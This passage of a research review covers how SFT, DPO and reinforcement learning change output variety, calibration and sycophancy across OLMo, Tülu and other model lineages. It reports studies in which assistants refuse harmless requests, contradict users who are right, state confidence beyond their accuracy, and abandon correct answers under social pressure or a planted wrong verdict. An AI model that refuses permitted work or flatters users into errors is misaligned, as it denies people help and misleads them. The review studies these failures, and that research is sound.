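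Part of the fall in branching factor comes from the model conditioning on its own text. When Yang replaced the beginning of an answer with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then fell again as the model continued, in both base and aligned models. The branching factor also depends on how a model divides text into tokens, so ratios between checkpoints of one lineage are more reliable than comparisons between model families.

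On story writing, the stage that narrowed OLMo 2 most was different at two sizes:

| OLMo 2, reduction in branching factor | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 42.3% | 20.5% |
| 13B | 14.9% | 25.6% |

DPO had a similar effect on variety at the two sizes, about 5 points apart, but SFT removed far less variety at 13B than at 7B. As a result, SFT appears to be the main cause of the narrowing at 7B, and DPO at 13B. It is better to report the size of each stage's effect, because naming only the stage with the largest effect hides that the ranking reversed because of a change in SFT's effect.

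SFT had a weaker effect at 13B, possibly because the larger base model responds differently to the same examples or because the training settings suit one size better. The difference could also be chance, since each size had one published run per stage and the comparison covers one kind of task. Repeating SFT at both sizes with several random seeds would test whether it is. Until someone does, a result at one size is weak evidence about which stage matters at another, even within a family that shares a recipe. Refusals of survey questions also depended on size, with a much larger safety tax in OLMo 3 at 32B than at 7B.

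### Variety on the three OLMo 3 routes

Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 OLMo 3 checkpoints, all 7B models, from different training routes. They recommend taking SFT responses from more than one or two teacher models when variety matters. Broader data did leave more variety after Instruct SFT, but DPO then removed the extra variety, and the final Instruct model's answers were slightly less varied than the Think model's.

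The RL-Zero models, which skipped SFT and DPO, kept 93% of the base model's variety on average, so reinforcement learning does not have to narrow a model's answers. But some of that variety may simply reflect how little training changed these models. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, their first answers were correct 50–61% of the time, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. A judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time.

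Karouzos and colleagues suggest that more specific rewards remove more variety, because the RL-Zero model for instruction following kept 99% of it and the one for code kept 88%. Their figures for individual tasks fit this only loosely. The model trained on general chat, which had the least specific rewards, kept about 87%. The 99% for instruction following also depends heavily on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, where that model's answers varied twice as much as the base model's. Without this test, the figure is about 93%.

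A stage's effect on a single task can also be the opposite of its average effect. On GSM8K, the variety of the Instruct model's answers was 0.105 after SFT, 0.141 after DPO and 0.078 after reinforcement learning, on a scale where 0 means identical. DPO reduced variety on average on this route but increased it on GSM8K, and reinforcement learning then reduced it to below its level after SFT. Rewarding correct answers probably concentrated the model on the most reliable way to solve such problems.

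Whether a loss of variety matters depends on what was lost, because a base model's answers vary partly by being wrong in different ways. To separate this from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues compared only the correct answers on tasks that have correct answers. On HumanEval, a programming test, less than 10% of the loss remained, so nearly all of the lost variety had come from failed programs. On IFEval, which tests precise instruction following, more than 80% of the loss remained.

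When a model's correct answers become less varied, developers gain less from sampling several answers to a problem and taking the most common one, because this helps only if the answers differ. On GSM8K, a vote among 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but Think's only from 93.0% to 93.4%. Part of this difference is a ceiling effect, since Think had little room to improve.

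Post-trained models also use more varied wording to say more similar things. On prompts for short stories, the score for varied wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the Think model, while the semantic distance between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A reader wouldn't notice this from one story, but would probably notice how similar the plots are after reading sixteen.

### Removing the reasoning text

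Think models write their reasoning before the answer, so the format itself might narrow what they say. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues inserted an empty reasoning section at the start of each reply, which made the model answer at once. They report that variety did not recover, apart from slight increases on stories and IFEval, and conclude that the loss lies in the weights.

Their own figures by task show that the three summarization tasks are a clear exception. The table gives the semantic distance between the final Think model's answers, and how often a judge preferred its summaries to the reference summaries.

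| Task | Variety, base model | Variety, Think | Variety, reasoning suppressed | Win rate, Think | Win rate, reasoning suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (Reddit posts) | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 | 38.2% | 12.5% |
| CNN/DailyMail (news) | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 | 97.8% | 49.6% |
| XSum (one-sentence news summaries) | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 | 96.0% | 73.9% |
| Mean of the other twelve tasks | 0.313 | 0.118 | 0.118 | – | – |

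Suppressing the reasoning restored most of the lost variety on TL;DR and about two-thirds of it on CNN/DailyMail. It did not change the average on the other twelve tasks. The conclusion that the loss of variety lies in the weights therefore holds for most tasks, but not for summarization.

The recovered variety may not be useful. Summaries got much worse without the reasoning, and bad summaries can differ from one another in many ways, just as wrong programs do. Summaries have no answer key, so filtering for correct answers can't rule this out. Comparing only summaries that a judge rates equally good would help. As Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge, suppressing the reasoning also puts the model in a situation its training did not cover, so some of the variety may come from confusion.

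### Models that grow more alike

The studies above measure variety within one model, while Qiu and colleagues measured how similar two models' answers are at each training stage. They compared OLMo 3 7B Instruct with Tülu 3 8B, which start from different base models, by putting 263 open-ended questions to the matching checkpoints of each and collecting at least 30 usable answers per question from each checkpoint. The average embedding distance between the two models' answers was 0.252 after SFT, 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after RLVR. For scale, the average distance was 0.176 between answers by different released models in their wider comparison, and 0.895 between randomly paired answers.

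Most of the convergence after SFT thus happens at DPO. Embedding similarity correlated only moderately (0.417) with human judgments of whether two answers meant the same thing. Matching answers sentence by sentence did better (0.606) and showed the same convergence, as did measures of shared wording.

The cause is less certain. Both lineages come from Ai2, and GPT models judged preference pairs for both, so the models may have learned similar preferences from similar judges. The DPO objective could also favor similar answers regardless of the data. Comparing two lineages whose preference data come from unrelated judges would help separate these explanations.

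The two models' answers became more similar in content but less similar in layout and style. Qiu and colleagues recorded whether each answer used headings, opened with a stock phrase such as "Great question" or ended with an offer of further help. Many of these differences became pronounced at SFT, and those in headings and in opening and closing phrases had grown further by the end of RLVR. The models became more similar in how densely they used lists. Differences in vocabulary range grew at DPO and shrank at RLVR.

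Comparing base and SFT checkpoints cannot show exactly when these habits arise. Qiu and colleagues had to give the base models three worked examples, so they treat those models only as a reference. They discarded 24% of the OLMo 3 base model's answers as unusable when the examples had no formatting and 9% when the examples were formatted, compared with less than 2% for the final model. Training on preference pairs that differ only in formatting is a more direct test of where these habits come from.

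### Quirks carried over from SFT data

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes how some habits come from accidental patterns in the training data. Developers assemble post-training data from many separate datasets, each meant to teach one behavior. If the prompts in a coding dataset happen to be unusually formal, a model can learn that a formal request calls for code. The model may then apply a good behavior in the wrong situation. For example, when asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13.

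To find such failures, Murray and colleagues built an automated search. It starts from a description of a failure, such as contradicting a user who is right, and a list of features that prompts can have. A language model writes prompts that combine up to five features, the tested model answers them, and a judge scores each answer from 0 to 100. The next round is more likely to use features from high-scoring prompts. For Tülu 3, the search returned 75 prompts for each failure. The failure occurred on 85% of the prompts for unwarranted contradiction, 97% of those for refusing harmless requests and 47% of those for unnecessary code.

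These figures measure how often the search succeeded, so they are weak evidence of how often ordinary users would encounter the failures. The features also came from the prompts in Tülu 3's own SFT data, which may have made its weaknesses easier to find than those of other models. The failures do recur, however. When Murray and colleagues reworded the best prompts in 20 ways and sampled 100 answers to each version, most kinds of failure still occurred in tens of percent of answers.

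A second tool traces a failure back to the examples that probably taught it. Murray and colleagues looked for failures in the final Tülu 3 model and searched for their causes in the SFT data. This makes sense only if the quirks survive DPO and reinforcement learning. The researchers report that the learned correlations do persist and that reinforcement learning does not easily remove them, though a quirk may become more or less frequent at each later stage, with no consistent direction.

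The training objectives help to explain this. DPO can discourage a habit only if the rejected responses show it more than the chosen ones. If both responses in a pair open with "Certainly!", those tokens add the same amount to both implicit rewards and don't affect the loss. If the habit happens to be slightly more common on one side, DPO will unintentionally strengthen or weaken it. RLVR likewise changes a habit only if it tends to accompany correct or incorrect answers. The direction of the change then depends on accidental associations in the later data, which are hard to predict from the SFT data.

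Removing the examples before SFT is therefore more reliable than hoping a later stage will correct the habit. The OLMo 2 team did this for one quirk by filtering out prompts about date cutoffs, the dates at which a model's knowledge ends. A teacher model's answer to such a prompt gives the teacher's own cutoff, and a model trained to reproduce it would state a date unrelated to its own pretraining text. Filtering works well here because the pattern is easy to search for, but developers are much less likely to notice in advance that the prompts in a dataset are unusually formal.

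## Calibration and confidence, stage by stage

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. An overconfident model is right less often than its confidence implies. Most experiments on how training affects calibration start from finished assistants, so they provide only indirect evidence about the stages in a released series of checkpoints.

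### Expected calibration error

The standard measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy there. With $N$ answers in total and $B_b$ the set of answers in bin $b$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{|B_b|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_b) - \text{conf}(B_b)\big|$$

| Invented numbers | Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Gap |
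|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-confidence bin | 20 | 40% | 9 (45%) | 5 points |
| Middle bin | 30 | 70% | 18 (60%) | 10 points |
| High-confidence bin | 50 | 95% | 40 (80%) | 15 points |

The ECE is 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 15 = 11.5 points. Average confidence is 76.5% and accuracy is 67%, so the model is overconfident by 9.5 points overall. The ECE is larger because it ignores the direction of each gap, and the model is slightly underconfident in the lowest bin.

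If a model is 100% confident in every answer, its ECE equals its share of wrong answers. Training that raises such a model's accuracy from 70% to 80% lowers its ECE from 30 points to 20, although its confidence is as uninformative as before. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that ECE can even be zero for a model with the same confidence in every answer, if that confidence equals its overall accuracy. Many studies therefore also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

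### Computed and stated confidence

Computed confidence comes from the model's probabilities. For a multiple-choice question, it is usually the probability of the chosen letter divided by the total probability of all the answer letters. Stated confidence is what the model writes when asked how sure it is. The two can differ. For example, a model may put 55% of its probability on B and then write that it is 95% sure.

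Any stage that makes a model's preferred answers more probable raises its computed confidence, as happens when answers become firmer after post-training. Stated confidence is text, so a model can learn it from examples of how people and assistants talk about certainty.

Open-ended answers have no short list of options to compare, so Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, ask the model whether its own answer is correct, "Yes" or "No", and read the probability of "Yes". This gives a computed confidence in the model's judgment about the answer, rather than in the answer itself.

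### The early finding and the released stages

Kadavath and co-authors (2022) and OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) found that base models were well calibrated and post-trained models less so. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites both and suggests that training on human feedback sharpens the output probabilities. Outsiders cannot repeat the two earlier comparisons because the models' weights are not public.

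The released lineages could be used to repeat the measurement, but no one seems to have published calibration errors for every stage of Tülu 3, OLMo 2 or OLMo 3. The closest result is in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, where Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) plot the expected calibration error (ECE) of a Llama 3.1 8B lineage after pretraining, SFT and DPO. They describe the DPO model as significantly overconfident. The preference-trained models in their experiments had ECEs between 14.2% and 20.1%.

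The last point in that series may not be the DPO checkpoint. Xiao and colleagues call the model "Llama3.1-8B-Tulu", a name that also fits the final Tülu 3 model. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) also reports overconfidence in Tülu 3 and OLMo 2. It labels one of its models the Tülu DPO version, but links to the release that *Answering in the User's Variety* lists as the final model, after RLVR. If such figures come from the final model, they include the effect of reinforcement learning as well as DPO.

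*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) reports that, on MMLU, the Llama 3.1 8B base model is well calibrated and its post-trained versions are markedly overconfident. This fits the early finding, but comparing only the two ends of the process doesn't show which stage introduces the overconfidence.

The published calibration figures for OLMo start from finished assistants. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) gives OLMo 2 7B Instruct an ECE of 0.79 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Further training with RLVR raised accuracy from 16.4% to 61.7% and lowered the ECE to 0.38. But 38.3% of the answers were still wrong, so a model that claimed certainty every time would also get an ECE of 0.38. On other tasks, accuracy barely changed and the ECE stayed at 0.48. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) also starts from a final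 model, OLMo 3 7B Instruct, so neither paper can show which training stage introduced the overconfidence.

Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per question from OLMo 3 7B and two other reasoning models. All three usually stated one of a few high confidence values, even when their answers were wrong, and fewer than 5% of responses gave a confidence below 0.5. A similar count on the SFT and DPO checkpoints would show when the low values disappeared.

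### Stated confidence before and after preference training

Leng and colleagues compared an older released pair, Tülu 2 7B before and after DPO, by asking each model to rate its confidence from 0 to 10 on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. They did the same with a Llama 3 8B model before and after reinforcement learning against a reward model. In both pairs, the SFT model's ratings were spread out, while the later model's clustered near the top of the scale.

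They then tested whether the rewards were a cause. They added a random confidence score to responses from a public benchmark and compared the rewards for the same response with a high score (7 to 10) and a low one (0 to 3). Reward models gave higher rewards to the high-confidence version whether the response was good or bad. Tülu 2 DPO showed the same bias when they scored responses with DPO's implicit reward. Ordinary preference data rarely contain explicit confidence scores, so this bias probably came from a more general preference for assured wording.

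But a rise in stated confidence doesn't always raise the calibration error. In Leng and colleagues' table, the Llama 3 model's ECE fell in 9 of 12 comparisons with its SFT starting point, although they write that standard reinforcement learning worsened calibration. The largest fall was on GSM8K with written-out reasoning, from 43.7% to 25.7%. The model's share of wrong answers fell from 45.2% to 26.1% on the same test, so higher accuracy explains almost all of the improvement. When Mistral 7B answered directly, its ECE rose on five of six datasets, by less than two percentage points each time.

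DPO can also reduce overconfidence if the preference pairs reward confidence that matches accuracy. *LoVeC* (2025) trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to attach confidence scores to the sentences of long answers, with preference pairs based on fact-checking. The model was still severely overconfident after the SFT version of the method but was better calibrated after the DPO version.

Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, studied stated confidence across the SFT, DPO and final checkpoints of Tülu 3 8B and of OLMo 2 at 7B and 13B. For each test question, they retrieved ten training examples worded like the question and answer, and ten worded like the request for a confidence score. They then estimated which group had more influence on the stated confidence by comparing each example's gradient with that of the test response.

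A ratio above 1 means that examples about the question's subject usually influenced the model's confidence more than text that merely mentions confidence. The ratio was 1.42 for the final OLMo 2 7B model and 0.78 for the 13B model, so text that merely mentions confidence had more influence on the larger model. DPO or RLVR raised the ratio in Tülu 3 but not in either OLMo 2 model, and no stage generally moved the ratio from one side of 1 to the other. Xia and colleagues take this as a hint that pretraining matters more. The method retrieves examples by shared words, so it can miss relevant text with different wording.

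The ratio doesn't measure calibration, but the experiment nearly provides the missing series. Xia and colleagues asked each checkpoint for a probability on up to 4,817 questions and used a judge model to score the answers. Computing ECE from such outputs at every stage would take little extra work.

### SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning from one model

Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B Instruct separately with SFT, DPO and GRPO, each for 1,600 steps. They tested the resulting models on four classification tasks, GSM8K, and TriviaQA with and without retrieved documents.

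| Average over seven tests | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues state in their abstract that GRPO and DPO degraded confidence reliability. In their table, however, ECE fell under all three methods, and AUROC dropped only for DPO. They acknowledge the lower ECE and attribute it to higher accuracy. Their results support the narrower claim that GRPO and DPO left most of the existing miscalibration in place, while SFT removed it.

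Almost all of the drop in DPO's average AUROC comes from GSM8K, where AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629. The average over the other six tests barely changed. Some of the miscalibration is underconfidence. On TriviaQA without documents, the GRPO model put almost no probability on "Yes" for half of its own answers, yet accuracy in the bins containing those answers ranged from 14% to 44%.

Xie and colleagues describe the training data as identical for the three methods, which is true of the prompts and correct answers. DPO also needs rejected answers, which the team had to invent. For classification and self-evaluation, they used a randomly chosen wrong label. For GSM8K and TriviaQA, they used an empty string, which teaches a model to prefer answering over silence but not to prefer right answers over wrong ones. The empty strings may have contributed to the loss on GSM8K, but AUROC rose on TriviaQA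 without documents, which also used them.

The amount of training differed as well. DPO used batches of 16 pairs and SFT used batches of 32 examples, so DPO went through half as many prompts in the same number of steps. Its learning rate was also half that of SFT. In GRPO, the model generated its own responses, eight per prompt. The experiment therefore compares three training recipes that use the same set of questions.

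Xie and colleagues argue that the objectives themselves explain the results. A small example shows how far this goes. Suppose that a model can't tell certain yes-or-no questions apart and that the right answer is "yes" for 60% of them. Let $p$ be the probability it gives to "yes". The SFT loss is lowest at $p = 0.6$, which is perfectly calibrated. Under a reward of 1 for each correct answer, the expected reward is

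$$0.6\,p + 0.4\,(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2\,p$$

which is highest at $p = 1$. Reinforcement learning thus favors certainty even when the evidence is weak.

The result for DPO depends on its settings. If "yes" is the chosen answer in a fraction $q$ of the pairs and "no" in the rest, the DPO loss from the first section is lowest at

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}} + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

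If the reference model is at 50% and $q = 0.6$, a $\beta$ of 1 gives $p = 0.6$, the same as SFT. SmolLM2's $\beta$ of 0.5 gives 0.69, and the 0.05 used by Xie and colleagues gives 0.9997. A short training run may stop well before $p$ gets that high, but the formula suggests that part of DPO's overconfidence comes from a small $\beta$ rather than from learning from pairs. Repeating the DPO run with several values of $\beta$ would test this.

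### Confidence before and after reasoning

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) compares SFT with GRPO on Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The training data was 500 examples of either CommonsenseQA or content moderation, where the model labels a prompt safe or unsafe. The table shows results averaged over the three sizes.

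| | CommonsenseQA: wrong answers | CommonsenseQA: ECE | Moderation: wrong answers | Moderation: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.0% | 22.6% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| After SFT | 23.7% | 7.4% | 13.6% | 4.2% |
| After GRPO | 20.2% | 18.7% | 11.5% | 11.3% |

SFT cut ECE to about 7% and 4%. It also lowered ECE to between 4% and 12% on two related datasets outside its training data. After GRPO, ECE is close to the share of wrong answers, especially in moderation, as it would be for a model that is certain of everything. Yaldiz and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the distribution of confidence scores, which barely changed.

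The two methods differ in more than their objective, because the SFT model answers at once while the GRPO model reasons first. Once the reasoning ends with "so the answer is B", the letter B is almost certain to follow, however doubtful the reasoning was. Yaldiz and colleagues themselves note that the final letter only extracts a decision the reasoning has already made. Some of the difference between SFT and GRPO therefore comes from measuring confidence at different points. A fairer measure of a reasoning model's confidence would be to sample its reasoning many times and count how often each answer comes up.

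Which method looks best can depend on where one measures confidence. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on one mixture of mathematics problems using three methods: SFT, GRPO, and on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model supplies token-by-token targets for the student's own responses. They measured confidence by how concentrated the next-token probabilities were.

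Before reasoning, the GRPO model's confidence was worse than chance at predicting which problems it would solve, with an average AUROC of 0.320, compared with 0.594 for the starting model and 0.526 for the SFT model. After reasoning, the ranking reversed. Taking a majority vote among only the 10% most confident solutions raised the GRPO model's accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8% but lowered the SFT model's from 59.8% to 54.4%. The GRPO model's largest gain, 11.4 points, was on a 30-problem competition, so it amounts to between three and four problems.

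These figures measure how well confidence ranks problems or solutions, so they don't contradict the ECE results. A model can have probabilities near 100% throughout and still be slightly more confident in its correct solutions. The SFT run also learned from a teacher's reasoning, filtered for correct final answers, so here too the methods used the same problems but different responses.

### SFT on translation, reading and mathematics

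*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tests SFT on longer outputs: English–Afrikaans translation, questions about a text, and GSM8K. It covers 216 combinations of task, model and scoring method, using six models and 12 ways of scoring confidence. After SFT, the scores got worse in 112 combinations (43 significantly) and better in 104 (47 significantly). Between the first and last pass over the training data, they got worse in 110 combinations, but only two of those changes were significant. Overall, the results split about evenly, with no general tendency for SFT to worsen calibration.

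Even that summary may be too strong, because the study may have scored entropy in the wrong direction. For all 18 pairs of model and task, the reported changes for average token probability and average token entropy have opposite signs and nearly the same size. High entropy means low confidence, so one would expect this pattern if the study had treated higher raw entropy as higher confidence. In that case, one real change would count as an improvement under one score and a deterioration under the other, which would almost automatically produce a nearly even split between improvements and deteriorations.

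The measure also differs from ECE. The study uses the prediction–rejection ratio, which shows whether discarding the least confident outputs raises the average quality of the rest. According to the study, a model's outputs before SFT may not be attempts at the task, which makes their confidence scores hard to interpret.

### From short tasks to an assistant's SFT stage

The clearest results in favor of SFT come from settings that resemble training a classifier. In the experiment by Yaldiz and colleagues, each example ends in one correct label, and the test questions have the same form. Xie and colleagues also trained their model to say whether its own answers were right, with the true verdict as the label. In both cases the training data show how often a given kind of answer is correct, which is the information calibration requires.

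An assistant's SFT data consist mostly of long responses from teacher models. If a teacher answers a rare factual question correctly and without expressing doubt, the student learns to answer such questions without expressing doubt, whether or not it has learned the facts. At best, the student's probabilities match how often the teachers give each answer. They match how often each answer is correct only to the extent that the teachers are right and the student can learn to predict their answers to new questions.

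Training a model to match a teacher can also lower its accuracy, which alone can raise ECE. When Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B on GSM8K's original solutions, its accuracy fell from 92.5% to 83.1%. Training it on its own correct solutions instead raised accuracy to 94.6%. Teacher responses resemble the original solutions in that the model did not write them, although an assistant's SFT data cover far more than one task.

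The starting models differ too. Xie and colleagues started from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning and had an ECE of 16.3%. Yaldiz and colleagues started from released Qwen3 models with ECEs of 17% to 30% on CommonsenseQA, so both had plenty of room to improve. Xiao and colleagues also fine-tuned preference-trained models, using questions from particular subjects, and their calibration methods reduced ECE to between 2.4% and 6.5%. These experiments are good evidence that a short round of SFT on labeled questions can make an overconfident assistant better calibrated.

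In a lineage, SFT starts from a base model that is often already well calibrated, so the same objective may increase calibration error there. Testing this would require the base, SFT, DPO and final checkpoints of Tülu 3 8B, one set of multiple-choice questions, and answer-letter probabilities in both the plain and the chat format. Reporting the share of wrong answers next to each ECE would show whether a change came from confidence or only from accuracy.

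## Assistants that share a base model

For most open model families, developers publish only a base model and a finished assistant. The pair design compares the two. This comparison gives only the sum of the changes from each training stage, so opposite effects can cancel. On SycEval, OLMo 3 7B Instruct abandoned correct answers 10.5 points less often than its base model. The rate fell by 17.9 points at SFT and then rose by 7.4 in the later stages, which the pair comparison does not show. Almost every open family has such a pair, so researchers can use the design to cover many families and sizes.

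A fork compares several assistants that different post-training routes produced from one base model. Llama 3.1 8B is a good example, because Meta's Instruct model, Ai2's Tülu 3 and Nous Research's Hermes 3 all start from it. A fork holds pretraining fixed, so any difference between the assistants arose afterwards. With $\theta_0$ for the base model and $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ for two of its assistants, the base model's score also cancels out:

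$$\big[B(\theta_a) - B(\theta_0)\big] - \big[B(\theta_b) - B(\theta_0)\big] = B(\theta_a) - B(\theta_b)$$

Researchers can compare two assistants trained from the same base model without getting the base model to answer questions. Comparing a base model with an assistant trained from it does require those answers, and the result can depend on how researchers get them.

### Suggested answers in five pairs

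In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared base models and assistants from five families with seven to nine billion parameters. They asked each multiple-choice question with and without a misleading cue. The seven cues included a user's suggested answer, an irrelevant fact, worked examples with wrong answers, and an invented earlier turn in which the assistant chose the wrong option. A model "flips" if it answers correctly without the cue but picks the cue's wrong option with it. It "resists" if it answers correctly both times.

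Across all cues, the Llama 3.1 base model flipped on 11 questions, and the assistant trained from it flipped on 5,953. In four of the five families, the base model flipped at most 4% as often as the assistant. Gupta and colleagues conclude that post-training, rather than pretraining, largely shapes susceptibility to the cues.

These raw counts exaggerate the contrast because far fewer of the base models' answers qualified for the comparison. The table uses the published counts for the suggested-answer cue to show flips as a share of all flips and resisted cases.

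| Suggested answer | Base: cases counted | Base: flipped | Assistant: cases counted | Assistant: flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 412 | 0.5% | 2,648 | 33.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 660 | 1.8% | 2,998 | 14.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 225 | 8.4% | 2,217 | 36.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 638 | 7.2% | 2,117 | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1,801 | 25.4% | 2,858 | 13.2% |

The gap remains large in four families, but the small number of cases is a reason for caution. The test must contain at least 2,998 cases, the number counted for Gemma's assistant. With about four options per question, a model that always gave the same letter would be right on roughly a quarter of them and would never flip. Only 8% to 22% of the cases were counted for the four base models that rarely flipped, so these models may barely have been answering the questions.

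The prompt format could explain this. Gupta and colleagues ran each base model in its assistant's chat template, so that only the weights differed, and took the most probable letter from A to P as the answer. A base model about to begin its reply with "I think" would count as choosing option I. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that base models rarely gave a usable letter after a misleading argument, and for that cue the OLMo 2 base model had no countable cases.

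Qwen2.5 is the exception on both counts. Its base model answered far more questions in this format, and it gave way to the cues more often than its assistant did (54% against 24% across all cues). Gupta and colleagues point out that Qwen's developers used earlier Qwen assistants to filter the pretraining data and to write some of it. This may have made the base model more assistant-like, but comparing two checkpoints cannot test that.

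In OLMo 2, the flip rate on questions that the model answered correctly without a cue rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after SFT. Some of this increase may come from SFT teaching the model to answer in a chat format. The results are good evidence that finished assistants follow misleading cues, but much weaker evidence that base models resist them.

### Firmer answers and larger pushes

De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied 23 pairs in six families and reached a different conclusion. Each question offered the correct answer and one plausible wrong answer. Eight prompts endorsed the wrong answer. Four presented it as the user's belief, each with a different level of certainty, and the other four used a majority, a random person, an expert or a bribe. Five control prompts supplied social context without endorsing an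 answer. Across all 56 models studied, the flip rate ranged from 17% for a very unsure user to 55% for an expert, and was below 1% for every control.

De Marez and colleagues compared base models with assistants only on questions that both models in a pair got right without pressure. Under pressure, the base models changed their answers 23.3% of the time and the assistants 16.3%.

They then compared how far the correct answer still led after a misleading claim, and split the difference between the two models into firmness and push, as Yao and colleagues did:

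$$\text{lead}_{\text{assistant}} - \text{lead}_{\text{base}} = \big(\text{firmness}_{\text{assistant}} - \text{firmness}_{\text{base}}\big) - \big(\text{push}_{\text{assistant}} - \text{push}_{\text{base}}\big)$$

The assistants exceeded their base models by a median of 10.75 logits in firmness and 2.67 in push. The claims moved the assistants further, but the assistants started much further from changing their answer. The range of leads is also generally about 3.9 times as wide in assistants as in base models. When De Marez and colleagues divided each push by the model's own spread of leads, the difference in push shrank to 0.15 standard deviations, which they could not distinguish from zero. The difference in firmness, scaled the same way, was still 1.10 standard deviations. Post-training made the models firmer but did not make them harder to move relative to their own scale.

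Part of the extra firmness may come from the format, since the assistants answered in a chat turn and the base models continued plain text. Yao and colleagues found that, for Mistral's assistant, the difference between the two formats was nearly as large as this gain in firmness.

The average benefit also depended on model size. Under each model's most damaging prompt, the assistant was more robust than its base model in 17 of the 23 pairs. Five of the six exceptions had four billion parameters or fewer, and the sixth was Qwen3 14B. Below seven billion parameters, post-training raised the worst-case flip rate by a median of 42 points where it did harm and lowered it by a median of 9 where it helped. The 7-point average benefit holds up when De Marez and colleagues resample the questions, of which only 87 were distinct, but not when they resample the model pairs.

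The benefit also varied with the kind of pressure. Assistants flipped 9.1 points less often than base models when the user stated a belief, 6.3 points less often when the prompt cited other people, and only 0.7 points less often when it offered a bribe. With bribes, post-training prevented 327 flips and caused 301 new ones. The median lead still rose by several logits because most questions were far from the point at which the model changes its answer, so they affected the median but not the flip rate.

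### How both results can hold

Both studies include Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2. Gupta and colleagues found that OLMo 2 7B's flip rate on suggested answers rose from 7% to 43% with post-training. De Marez and colleagues found that, among pairs with more than four billion parameters, only Qwen3 14B became less robust. Three differences between the studies could explain the different results.

The most likely cause is the format used for the base models. In plain text, a base model can answer the question, so the cue can change its answer. In an unfamiliar chat template, it may give much the same reply with or without the cue. The result for Qwen2.5 supports this explanation. Its base model was the only one that often answered in the chat template, and it also often gave way to the cue. Post-training then made it more robust.

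The studies also count different questions. De Marez and colleagues used the same questions for both models in a pair. Gupta and colleagues' flip rates for the assistants include thousands of questions for which the base model had no countable answer, and the assistants may answer many of these with little confidence. This difference probably matters less than the format. De Marez and colleagues sorted their questions into four groups by firmness, and the assistants flipped less often than the base models in all four.

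The third difference is the cues, since some of those used by Gupta and colleagues only make sense in a conversation. When given an invented earlier turn, the OLMo 2 assistant adopted the wrong answer about 99% of the time. Post-training could plausibly make a model both more responsive to what was said earlier in a chat and less easily swayed by a claim placed next to a factual question.

The two studies are compatible with post-training increasing both firmness and push. If so, whether flips become more or less common depends on which increased more for the questions and cues tested. One could check this by running the suggested-answer prompts on the base models as plain text and counting only the questions that both models in a pair get right.

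### A planted verdict and a neutral turn

Huang and Cai avoid part of this problem by writing the model's first answer themselves. They use 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages, 504 of them from pretraining. The checkpoints include forks from the 8B and 70B Llama 3.1 base models and the 7B and 32B OLMo 3 base models.

In each trial, the model reads a short first-person account, such as one by someone who baked peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The user asks whether the act was morally wrong or acceptable. Huang and Cai insert an assistant turn giving one of the two verdicts, then a second user turn, and measure the probability of each verdict word in the model's next answer. They test every account with each verdict. The main set has 240 moral accounts, and a second set has 240 factual claims to judge true or false.

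Planting the verdict gives every checkpoint the same starting point, so the set of questions stays the same from stage to stage. But the model might never have given the planted verdict itself, so when it changes the verdict, it may be returning to the answer it would have given on its own, or correcting a mistake.

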